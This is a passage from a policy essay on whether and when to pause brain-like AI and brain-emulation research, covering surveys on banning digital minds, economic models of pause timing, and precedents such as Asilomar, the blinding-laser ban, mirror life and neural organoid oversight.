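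He also has little confidence in the institutions that would have to impose a moratorium. From 2018 to 2020 he served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, and he says the group removed artificial suffering from its final documents mainly because industry lobbyists saw any serious discussion of long-term risks as bad for marketing. He concludes that scientists must first find a solution themselves. That could produce professional rules fairly soon, but they would not bind anyone outside the profession.

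### What experts and the public think of a ban

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers and other academics. They defined a "digital mind" as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and for most questions it also had to have at least roughly a human's capacity for happiness and suffering. The median participant gave a 20 per cent chance that one would exist by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040 and 50 per cent by 2050, when Metzinger's moratorium would end.

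Their median estimates for different kinds of system were:

| Kind of system | Could be conscious in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Other systems, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| Machine learning systems | 70% | 50% |

The experts also gave a median 20 per cent chance that nobody would ever create a digital mind. The second row covers neuromorphic chips together with quantum computers and designs nobody has thought of yet. The experts considered brain simulation the most plausible route to machine consciousness, but not the one most likely to produce it first. A moratorium on brain-like research alone would therefore leave open the route they consider most urgent.

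The survey also asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good). The median answer was 5, and only 8 of the 65 respondents called it bad. That is fairly strong support, but Caviola and Saad told participants to ignore whether anyone could enforce the moratorium, and the difficulty of enforcement is the main practical objection to Metzinger's version. They also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already consider digital minds important.

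Public support for a ban is higher than forecasters expected. Since 2021 the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has asked US adults whether they support "a global ban on the development of sentience" in robots or AIs. Forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted that about 24 per cent would agree in 2021, but 58 per cent did. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 62 per cent for 2023 and 66 per cent for late 2024, when the institute surveyed 1,099 people chosen to match the US population. These percentages exclude people who answered "no opinion".

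Support for the ban depends partly on who answers. In late 2024 the institute asked the same questions of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and 57 per cent backed the ban. They had more experience with AI than the other sample, but differences in experience, age, income and politics did not reliably explain why the two groups' attitudes differed. For 2023, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives 70 per cent instead of 62, probably because the institute ran more than one survey that year. Chance alone can move a result from a sample of about a thousand people by about three points either way, so the rise from 58 to 66 per cent is probably real, but the smaller changes between surveys may be due to chance.

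It is less clear what people had in mind when they agreed. In the representative sample of 2024, only 35 per cent thought sentient AI could ever exist, so many people who supported a ban were unsure that sentient AI was possible. In 2023, 71 per cent also wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans and 72 per cent robot-human hybrids, which looks more like general unease about merging people with machines than concern that a program might suffer. On the question closest to brain emulation, 59 per cent opposed uploading human minds to computers, but people can oppose something without wanting a law against it.

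The ban question also did not mention any cost. Fernandez and colleagues compare it with factory farming, which many people say in surveys that they dislike, even though they keep buying its products. They suggest asking how much more people would pay each month for a more humane language model. The answers would be more useful for judging support for a ban on ordinary AI, which millions of people use, than for a ban on human emulation, which has no customers yet. A politician who proposed banning human emulation could therefore probably rely on the existing support for longer.

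## Decision models of halting now or later

Because of the Collingridge dilemma, people who agree that a line of research should eventually stop may still disagree about when. Economists and philosophers have modeled the choice of when to stop for AI in general, and some of their results change when the research is brain-like.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a government can halt some brain-like research now, or wait and halt it only after a warning, such as an accident that does limited damage. The choice depends on six quantities:

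- p, the chance of a disaster if nobody halts the research
- L, the loss if the disaster happens
- B, the benefits that an early halt gives up
- e, the chance that an early halt works
- q, the chance that a warning comes in time
- s, the chance that a halt after the warning works

An early halt prevents an expected loss of pLe and costs B. Waiting prevents an expected loss of pLqs, because the warning has to come and the halt then has to work. Halting now is therefore better when

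pL(e − qs) > B

Let p = 0.05, L = 1000, B = 10, e = 0.6 and q = 0.5. The expected loss without a halt is 0.05 × 1000 = 50. An early halt prevents 50 × 0.6 = 30 of this, and subtracting B leaves a net gain of 20. If s = 0.8, waiting prevents 50 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20, so the two options tie. If s = 0.4, waiting prevents only 10, so halting now is better.

These numbers only illustrate the formula and are not estimates. The formula leaves a lot out. The loss may grow as the technology spreads, and a late halt gives up benefits too, possibly larger ones. A false alarm could stop harmless research. A failed halt might drive the work to less careful people, which would make it worse than no halt. The formula also assumes that a government whose early halt fails cannot try again after a warning.

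De Garis's claim that artificial brains would be too useful to suppress lowers both e and s, so the decision depends on which falls more. If e falls to 0.4 and s falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because people become dependent on the machines, then 50 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 15, which is more than 10, so halting now is better. If e falls to 0.2 and s only to 0.4, then 50 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0, so waiting is better. With these numbers, an early halt with less than a 20 per cent chance of working isn't worthwhile even if a late halt is certain to fail.

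De Garis forecast that families would have little to lose at first and a great deal after thirty years, which implies that s falls faster. His forecast supports an early halt more than it supports his advice to wait, unless an early halt is already close to hopeless. It probably isn't close to hopeless for the search for the brain's core algorithm, which has investors but no customers.

### Waiting in order to learn

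In the illustration, the government waits for a warning. It could also wait to see whether time passes without anything going wrong. People learn this way in the model from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), which studies how fast an economy should adopt a powerful technology.

Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some sectors can't switch back. At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If μ is the probability that one is, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, each quiet year makes people more optimistic:

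yearly fall in μ = λμ(1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance that a disaster is coming, μ, starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. A sector should switch to the new technology once its yearly gain from doing so exceeds μ × λ × η × the loss it would suffer if it couldn't switch back, where λ is the yearly rate at which a coming disaster arrives and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. They set η at one half and let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output.

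If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption of a new one that improves by 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent. The faster-improving technology takes longer, even though it is better, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay takes away only a small part of its very large long-run benefits. Its adoption still starts earlier. By the paper's formula, the first sectors switch after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower one.

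The result depends on the damage being large and lasting. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, it is best to adopt the technology faster when it improves faster. The result also depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger even if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification, since people can often recognise a misuse before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early use might teach more or add to the risk.

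This assumption fits brain-like research poorly. If nobody builds a human emulation for 20 years, the absence of accidents will not show whether emulations suffer. In the model, the new technology also keeps improving while adoption is delayed. The model therefore supports selling brain-like AI slowly once it exists, but gives much less support to closing the laboratories that develop it.

The rule does give a reason to delay publication. Nobody can withdraw a learning algorithm once it is public, so η is close to 1 and the rule calls for more caution than in the example.

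Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt the technology too early, because a firm bears only part of the damage it causes. They suggest taxing its use or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until it looks safer. A government could apply this to brain-like AI by allowing implants and low-power chips while delaying products built on the cortex's learning algorithm.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans is less keen on advance restrictions. Making companies pay for harm afterwards works better in many of his scenarios, though the best rule depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. Liability is attractive for early brain-like products because regulators don't have to guess which will be dangerous. But nobody could collect compensation after human extinction, and an emulation that suffers has no standing to sue.

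### How much danger economic growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his main model, no one learns anything by waiting.

In his model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Each further year brings more growth but risks everything people already have, so they should stop when

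value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ δ

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent. If the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, the ratio of growth to risk (g ÷ δ) is 10, and people should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, g ÷ δ is 5, which is already below 6, so they should stop at once.

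How long they should continue at the lower risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people who already have plenty, which economists describe with the coefficient of risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Best time to use the AI at 1% yearly risk | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (extra consumption keeps much of its value) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
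| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 (extra consumption soon loses its value) | 2.4 years | 1.27-fold | 2% |

With a coefficient of 1, raising the yearly risk by one percentage point shortens the best time from 40 years to zero. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up", so the model can't show which answer is right. He makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. An extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life compensate directly for the risk of death and can justify much larger risks.

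Like de Garis, Jones has people take the benefits first and stop later. But in Jones's model the first year is as dangerous as the last, whereas de Garis expected decades of harmless household machines before the danger. Pausing achieves nothing in Jones's simple model because the AI becomes no safer during the pause. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover decisions about pausing. After an August 2025 correction to the post's code, the model's best pause is longer than zero in some cases.

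For brain-like research, g should include only the growth that the research adds beyond what other AI would provide. At a ratio of 6, this added growth has to be at least six times the yearly extinction risk. If brain-like AI adds one percentage point to growth, the research is worth continuing only if the extinction risk is below about 0.17 per cent a year. If language models would provide all the growth anyway, higher consumption cannot justify any extinction risk from the research.

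Jones also notes that poor people have more to gain from higher consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble than rich people. A halt that seems prudent to voters in a rich country may look much worse to people in a poor one.

### Waiting while people die

Delay looks most harmful if AI could cure ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

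If the choice is between launching now and never, a launch that kills everyone with probability x still raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold falls to 33 per cent if success would add only 20 years to people's lives, so the result depends mostly on assuming that success would let people live very long lives.

Most people would want to know whether they could wait for something safer. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the danger over time and looks for the best delay, t:

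t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which it declines, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates today (1/40) and after success (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best. If the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years. After that, another year of waiting would lose more expected life through ordinary deaths than it would save through greater safety.

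| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. When it improves very fast, the safety work is soon finished. The longest delays are best when safety improves at a moderate rate, or when the initial risk is extreme. The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. With a 50 per cent initial risk and 1 per cent yearly improvement, discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year changes the best plan from an immediate launch to a delay of 29 years.

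Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. He expects a "safety windfall" when the first AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with safety work. In his scenarios the danger falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent a year for the year after that, then more slowly. With AGI five years away, an initial risk of 50 per cent and safety improving by 5 per cent a year until then, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. Under his advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", people who could also bring AGI forward should skip the five years and take the 1.3-year pause straight away.

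He also considers a developer who decides after each safety test whether to launch. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent and doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results justify an earlier launch. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

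In *full speed ahead*, Häggström places *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* among arguments for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his models support any particular policy on their own, and the paper sets aside the interests of future generations, though counting them could change the answer completely. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, when future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Häggström has good reason to worry about readers who consider a 97 per cent risk acceptable, since few people think that only the living matter.

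Bostrom's argument for haste mostly doesn't apply to a halt that covers only brain-like AI. Deaths during the delay count against the halt only if the halted research would have prevented them. If language-model companies can reach superintelligence without copying the cortex, stopping the search for the cortex's learning algorithm would cause few or no additional deaths. Bostrom's argument applies again if governments also halt every other route to AGI. Brain mapping is a separate case because its potential medical benefits depend on the maps themselves.

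### Computing power and brain data during a pause

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and people have argued since about when a pause would do the most good. They usually assume that computing power limits how fast AI can advance. Brain emulation is limited mainly by a lack of neural recordings and wiring maps, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to it.

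A common objection to a pause is that companies would keep making chips and discovering better algorithms, so they could train much stronger systems very quickly once it ended. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI first. In an extreme case, the pause could last until dangerous AI can run on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody could control it.

Li Gan replies in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that a laboratory can use the extra computing power for safety. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples each year, and a laboratory normally uses half of it to make AI more capable. After a year's pause, the laboratory could follow its original schedule, one year late, with only an eighth of its computing power, and use the rest for safety research and customers. If it puts all the spare power into safety, the chance of catastrophe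 is 8 per cent instead of 75, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

Gan takes the scale of the danger from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The plan works only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Someone must also hold the laboratory to the slower schedule after the pause, and if regulators can't, the original objection still applies.

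The effect of pausing emulation research depends on which activity stops. If a government halts modelling but lets mapping continue, maps will accumulate, and modellers may advance suddenly when the halt ends. If it also halts mapping and recording, the data won't accumulate. Cheaper chips help little without that data. But chips would matter a great deal after the first successful emulation, because they would determine how many copies people could run.

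The objection applies more fully to the search for the cortex's learning algorithm. A program like Monty needs no new brain scans, so faster computers could help its designers as soon as a pause ended. But if Flourish is right that such an algorithm needs very little power, today's computers could already run many copies of it. A pause would then allow more copies to run, increasing a danger that already existed.

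### When a pause helps safety research most

If Bostrom is right about the safety windfall, a pause just before deployment is worth more than an equally long pause today. Gan accepts that later research may be more productive, but points out that a late pause can't undo risks people have already taken. He also separates the danger of using existing AI systems from the danger of building stronger ones. A pause in development removes only the second danger, because existing systems stay in use.

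The argument for a late pause is partly right for brain-like AGI, because engineers could learn more about a machine's drives by testing the machine than by imagining it. But neuroscientists don't need the machine to study the circuits for compassion, as Byrnes proposes, so they could do that work during an early pause on cortical algorithms.

The argument for pausing later is much weaker if the fear is artificial suffering, because the first real system, though the most informative one to study, might also be the first to suffer. A late pause also does little about partial emulations, since AI companies may by then have taken the pieces they need.

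### Spending political support or missing the moment

A pause that comes too early may look pointless. Bostrom warns that people could then refuse to pause later, when it would do more good, and that those who raised the alarm could lose credibility if no catastrophe follows. He concedes that a failed call for a pause might also bring more money for safety research.

The illustrative formula can include this cost. Suppose that an early halt may fail, and that a second attempt after a warning then has a chance s′ of working, lower than s because the failure used up political support. The comparison becomes

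pL[e + (1 − e)qs′ − qs] > B

In the tied example, s was 0.8. If a failed early halt halves the later chance to 0.4, the left side is 50 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4) = 14, which is more than 10, so halting now is still better. People who want to save political support for later have to show that an early failure would make a later halt almost impossible, or that an early halt is unlikely to work.

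This worry doesn't depend on chips or brain data, so it also applies to brain-like research. It is probably weaker for emulation or organoid computing, since few voters would notice a halt. A ban on brain mapping would use up much more support, because patients' groups would oppose it and its backers would have no accident to cite.

An early pause may also last too long. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off entering cold water with the same excuse. In emulation, repeated extensions could amount to a permanent ban, because the few specialists would find other jobs. An emulation halt might also become pointless if AI development continued. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, the case for promoting emulation is stronger if emulation and other AI are likely to arrive at about the same time. A long halt on emulation alone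 would make that timing less likely.

Waiting carries the opposite risk: *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing advanced AI, warns that governments may lose their chance to act because AI advances within months. It recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, whether or not one expects AI to turn out well. This is a sensible answer to the worry about political support, because a government can train inspectors and agree on a trigger for a halt without stopping anyone's work.

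A leading company could also pause on its own near the end, but not for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a rival six months behind and finds that the leader can pause for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. The figure largely reflects the model's assumptions, which include a 12-month catch-up time. In brain mapping, a leader might be able to pause longer, since a rival would need microscopes, proofreaders and years of imaging.

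For the same reason, a government that waits to halt mapping has a fairly good chance of acting in time. It could halt or review the work when somebody completes a mouse connectome, and it would probably see that coming years ahead. Research on learning algorithms has no such milestone. One team could find the cortex's method using ordinary computers and tell nobody, or publish it before a regulator understood what it was. In the formula, q may be high for mapping and close to zero for algorithms. If q is zero, planning to halt later prevents nothing, however well a late halt would have worked.

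## Technologies restricted before they were in use

An early halt on brain-like AI research would achieve little if nobody obeyed it, and no one can measure how likely people are to obey. But scientists and governments have sometimes limited a technology before anyone depended on it, including gene splicing, lasers designed to blind, and organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Scientists who grow human brain tissue also considered the dangers early, but decided against a halt. These cases don't show how often early halts succeed, because people forget the warnings that everyone ignored, but they help explain why people agreed to stop and what they gave up.

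### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried the genes into people's intestines, and in 1971 Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a method simple enough for many laboratories to use.

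In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They urged only caution about splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. No one had fallen ill from such work, or knew whether anyone would. The halt was to last until an international meeting could assess the risks.

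About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger, and to keep a few experiments off limits. The American research agency NIH turned this into detailed rules in June 1976, with two scales of containment:

- Physical containment ran from P1, which was ordinary good practice on an open bench, to P4, which required airlocks and sealed cabinets.
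- Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a strain so weak that at most one cell in 100 million should keep the foreign DNA going outside the laboratory, with tests in animals to confirm it.

A biologist who wanted to clone random pieces of monkey DNA could choose a P4 laboratory with a moderately weakened strain, or a P3 laboratory with the weakest one.

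Biologists could test whether their fears were justified because the work continued under containment. The laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut, and bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus proved far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to loosen the rules in 1979, and by 1982 most experiments needed only the lightest precautions or none. That year, American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

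The halt itself delayed two kinds of experiment by about seven months. The rules that followed hindered research more. In 1978, P4 laboratories were so scarce that a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to use a military laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, and the attempt failed.

Scientists had several reasons to comply. The people who asked for the halt were leaders of the field and had stopped their own experiments. Most American laboratories depended on NIH grants, so NIH could enforce its rules without a new law. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the participants that victims of an accident could sue them, and many preferred to write their own rules before Congress did. But by the time of the meeting, James Watson, who had signed the letter, wanted the halt lifted.

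Critics objected to who attended the meeting and what they discussed. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers had excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, and limited the discussion to accidental infection, which biologists felt able to judge. The good safety record since then therefore vindicates them only on accidental infection. A similar meeting of neuroscientists might write careful rules for handling brain data and never discuss what an AI company would do with a copied piece of cortex.

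Containment is also harder to apply to software, because a stolen learning algorithm works just as well on the thief's computer, whereas a weakened bacterium dies outside the laboratory. Biologists could check whether *E. coli* survived in the gut, but nobody has a test for whether an emulation suffers. Graded rules may suit brain-like research, but regulators would find it much harder to tell when to relax them.

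### Blinding lasers

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the early 1990s several countries were developing portable lasers that could burn a person's retina from far away, and a Chinese company offered one for sale in 1995. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in the 1980s. The International Committee of the Red Cross then gathered medical and military experts to study these weapons and pressed for a ban. Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes.

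In October 1995, states adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the unaided eye, or transferring them to anyone. The protocol took effect in 1998 and now binds more than 100 states. They may keep laser rangefinders, laser bomb guidance, lasers that attack optical equipment, and dazzlers that blind people briefly. Accidental blinding from the legitimate use of a permitted laser isn't a violation. The protocol doesn't forbid research or manufacture, or provide for inspections.

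Armies gave up very little by accepting a ban on blinding lasers, because they already had many other ways to put a soldier out of action. A cheap portable laser in the hands of a guerrilla group would also have threatened their own pilots. If the weapons were used, governments could expect public revulsion and would have to care for blinded veterans for life. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy a few weeks before the agreement, and then cancelled a laser weapon that was close to production.

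De Garis thought that military rivals could never give up intelligent machines unless a world state forced them to. The laser protocol is a weak counterexample to the general claim that rivals can't restrain themselves, because armies expected so little advantage from the weapon. An army that expected a brain-like AI to plan its campaigns would give up far more by accepting a ban.

The laser ban's wording would also be harder to reuse for brain emulation. An expert can learn a good deal about a laser's purpose from its power, wavelength and aiming system. Metzinger's moratorium on research that aims at artificial consciousness also depends on purpose, but inspecting an emulation's code would not show whether its builders wanted it to feel anything.

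### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has built one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, estimates that the first is perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

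Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not notice a microbe built from mirror-image molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise mirror bacteria either. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of these dangers in a *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), and a 299-page technical report set out the evidence. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the scientists accepted that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients, but thought a sufficiently robust one might still thrive.

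Several of the 38 had hoped to see mirror organisms built. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* recounts that Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US government grant for mirror cell research. They gave up a scientific ambition and some grant money. The 38 did not ask chemists to give up mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them.

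The halt rests on statements by scientists and funders and on a series of conferences, the latest in Singapore in September 2026. No treaty or dedicated law backs it. Mint reports that the halt has held so far. Scientists have not yet had much temptation to break it, since nobody could build a mirror bacterium today.

One reason people oppose or doubt the halt is that the danger is uncertain. The Russian-language *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news) reports that British scientific advisers thought reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also hinder some of the ways it infects cells. A defender of the halt can answer that settling this question is a poor reason to build the organism, even if building it is the only sure way to do so.

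That answer makes the halt's end condition hard to meet. Researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that mirror life should not be created "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that it would pose no severe risks. If only a living mirror bacterium could demonstrate this convincingly, the pause amounts to a ban. Metzinger's moratorium has the same weakness, because the experiments that explain artificial suffering may be the first to cause it.

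Others worry about useful research close to the forbidden kind. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which work to restrict, or to regulate mirror molecules without impeding legitimate science. The hardest example is a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins. A mirror version would let chemists make long mirror proteins much more easily, but a mirror cell would need one too. Chemists who want mirror-protein drugs could therefore unintentionally build a large part of a mirror organism. Similarly, a team that wants to emulate a person might give AI companies a working emulation of part of the cortex.

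The signatories who wrote for Think Global Health think scientific self-restraint is not enough, because a determined person could ignore it once the technology exists. The Straits Times article calls for global rules and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Such checks would let regulators monitor physical materials, but a search for the cortex's learning algorithm needs no unusual materials that a supplier could refuse to deliver.

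### Neural organoids

Nobody has halted research on neural organoids, the small cultures of human brain tissue that some companies now train to compute. Of the cases in this section, this research is the closest to artificial brains, and its researchers had the most to lose from a halt.

The largest organoids contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, according to the Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026). They grow no more than a few millimetres across because oxygen has to soak in from outside, though researchers are trying to give them blood vessels. The report mentions organoids that lived for nearly two years, and scientists have since kept some alive for five, according to Tangermann's *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* (2026). Researchers also join organoids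 into larger structures called assembloids. Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford linked four to reproduce the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain.

Alta Charo, a bioethicist interviewed in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*, says the network lacks the circuits needed to feel pain. In the same report, Insoo Hyun, who helped write the stem cell profession's organoid guidelines five years earlier, recalls that the group chose to "wait and see" because it was unclear how soon organoids would become concerning. "We've gotten to the point rather quickly," he says. Hyun is describing the Collingridge dilemma as someone who faced it.

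*The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid and assembloid research* (Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues, *Science*, November 2025) called for a continuing international process to monitor and advise the field, but did not ask anyone to stop. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor and one of the paper's 17 authors, told The Scientist (*As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*) that oversight has a gap because separate committees protect human subjects and laboratory animals, and organoids are neither. The profession's guidelines require scientists only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex, and the profession has substantially revised them just three times in 18 years.

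Days after the article appeared, Pașca and Greely brought about 70 people to Asilomar. They invited patient advocates, journalists, lawyers and social scientists as well as biologists, and put biological weapons on the agenda, so they avoided some of the faults of the 1975 meeting. The resulting report, published in September 2026, proposes two to three years of work on draft guidelines, a system for tracking the field, and a design for a permanent organisation. Some participants wanted to require a full ethical review for any organoid that reached a set size, complexity or level of function.

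The participants mostly wanted "light touch" guidance. Journals could ask authors for proof of ethical review, and funders could attach conditions to grants. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), a short version from the Dana Foundation, one of the meeting's sponsors, describes "remarkable convergence". Greely was more cautious and saw no "obvious consensus" on what the oversight should be, according to Stanford Law School's copy of *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*.

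### Why they chose oversight

Part of the reason was scientific. The participants thought that today's organoids probably can't feel anything, because they lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that seem essential to consciousness in mammals. Organoids also have no senses or body unless someone transplants them into an animal. But the participants admitted that there is no agreed measure of consciousness, and that many scientists now take seriously the possibility that bees, which have fewer neurons than some organoids, are sentient.

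The Asilomar Conference report concludes from this uncertainty that prohibiting research "based on speculation seems unwarranted", and recommends monitoring the research and being willing to restrict it later. Metzinger concludes from the same uncertainty that nobody should take the risk. They disagree about which side bears the burden of proof. The report's position is reasonable for simple organoids in a dish, but it depends on somebody noticing the dangerous stage in time, and one working group at the meeting pointed out that nobody knows how much organoid research is being done.

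Medical benefit probably mattered more than any argument about consciousness. Advocates for families affected by Rett syndrome, severe autism and Alzheimer's disease were at the meeting and made clear that they did not want the research to slow down. They supported oversight partly because a scandal could cost the field its funding. Most of what they hope for is still some way off, but Guo-li Ming's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania already grows organoids from patients' brain tumours to find a drug that works on each one.

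The American government had also committed itself to organoids. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* reports that the US drug regulator said in April 2025 that it would promote them as an alternative to animal tests, and that NIH put $87 million into a centre to standardise the methods. A halt would have set the organisers against patients, regulators and their own funders. Pașca's laboratory also depends on organoids, so he had an interest in the outcome. Berg had a similar interest in 1975, but his group still stopped some of its work for a time.

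De Garis's argument about usefulness fits organoids better than it fits artificial brains. Before organoids had produced many treatments, they already had enough defenders to make a halt unattractive. A technology may therefore become hard to stop well before families depend on it. Its defenders need to offer a believable promise to people who are suffering now.

That promise doesn't extend to organoid computing. Some participants asked whether it met any compelling need, and Pașca is scornful of the companies' claims. "The P.R. has gone way ahead of what's been done," he told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2025). The conference could have recommended a halt on training organoids to compute without taking anything from the families. Instead, it recommended guidance on donors' consent and left the deeper questions to continuing academic discussion.

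### What donors agreed to

Organoids are grown from a person's cells, and many donors gave broad consent to research years before anyone thought of using neurons as computers. Some might accept a study of autism but object to their cells becoming part of a machine. The participants at Asilomar could not agree on how specific consent should be, since a form listing every possible use would be unworkable and a vague one hardly respects the donor. Greely thinks controversial uses need "something more than just a blanket consent". In July 2026, *Nature* published an article on donors' consent to biocomputing. *Neural organoids*, a 2026 British report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, says that even broad consent must be sufficiently informed.

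A strict consent rule would bar computing companies from using many existing cell lines without restricting medical research. But it would only delay the companies, because stem cells can multiply more or less indefinitely, so one willing donor could supply a company for years. The rule would protect donors from having their cells used in ways they didn't expect or want, but it wouldn't protect an organoid that might one day suffer.

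On 29 October 2026 the Nuffield Council announced an alliance to write guidance on neural organoid research in the United Kingdom. The announcement, *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, lists regulators of human tissue, health research and animal experiments among the members. The alliance plans to cover consent, animal welfare and what "sentience" should mean for an organoid, and will consider organoids combined with computers. Its best-practice guidance will not be law, but members who already regulate laboratories could use it in their decisions.

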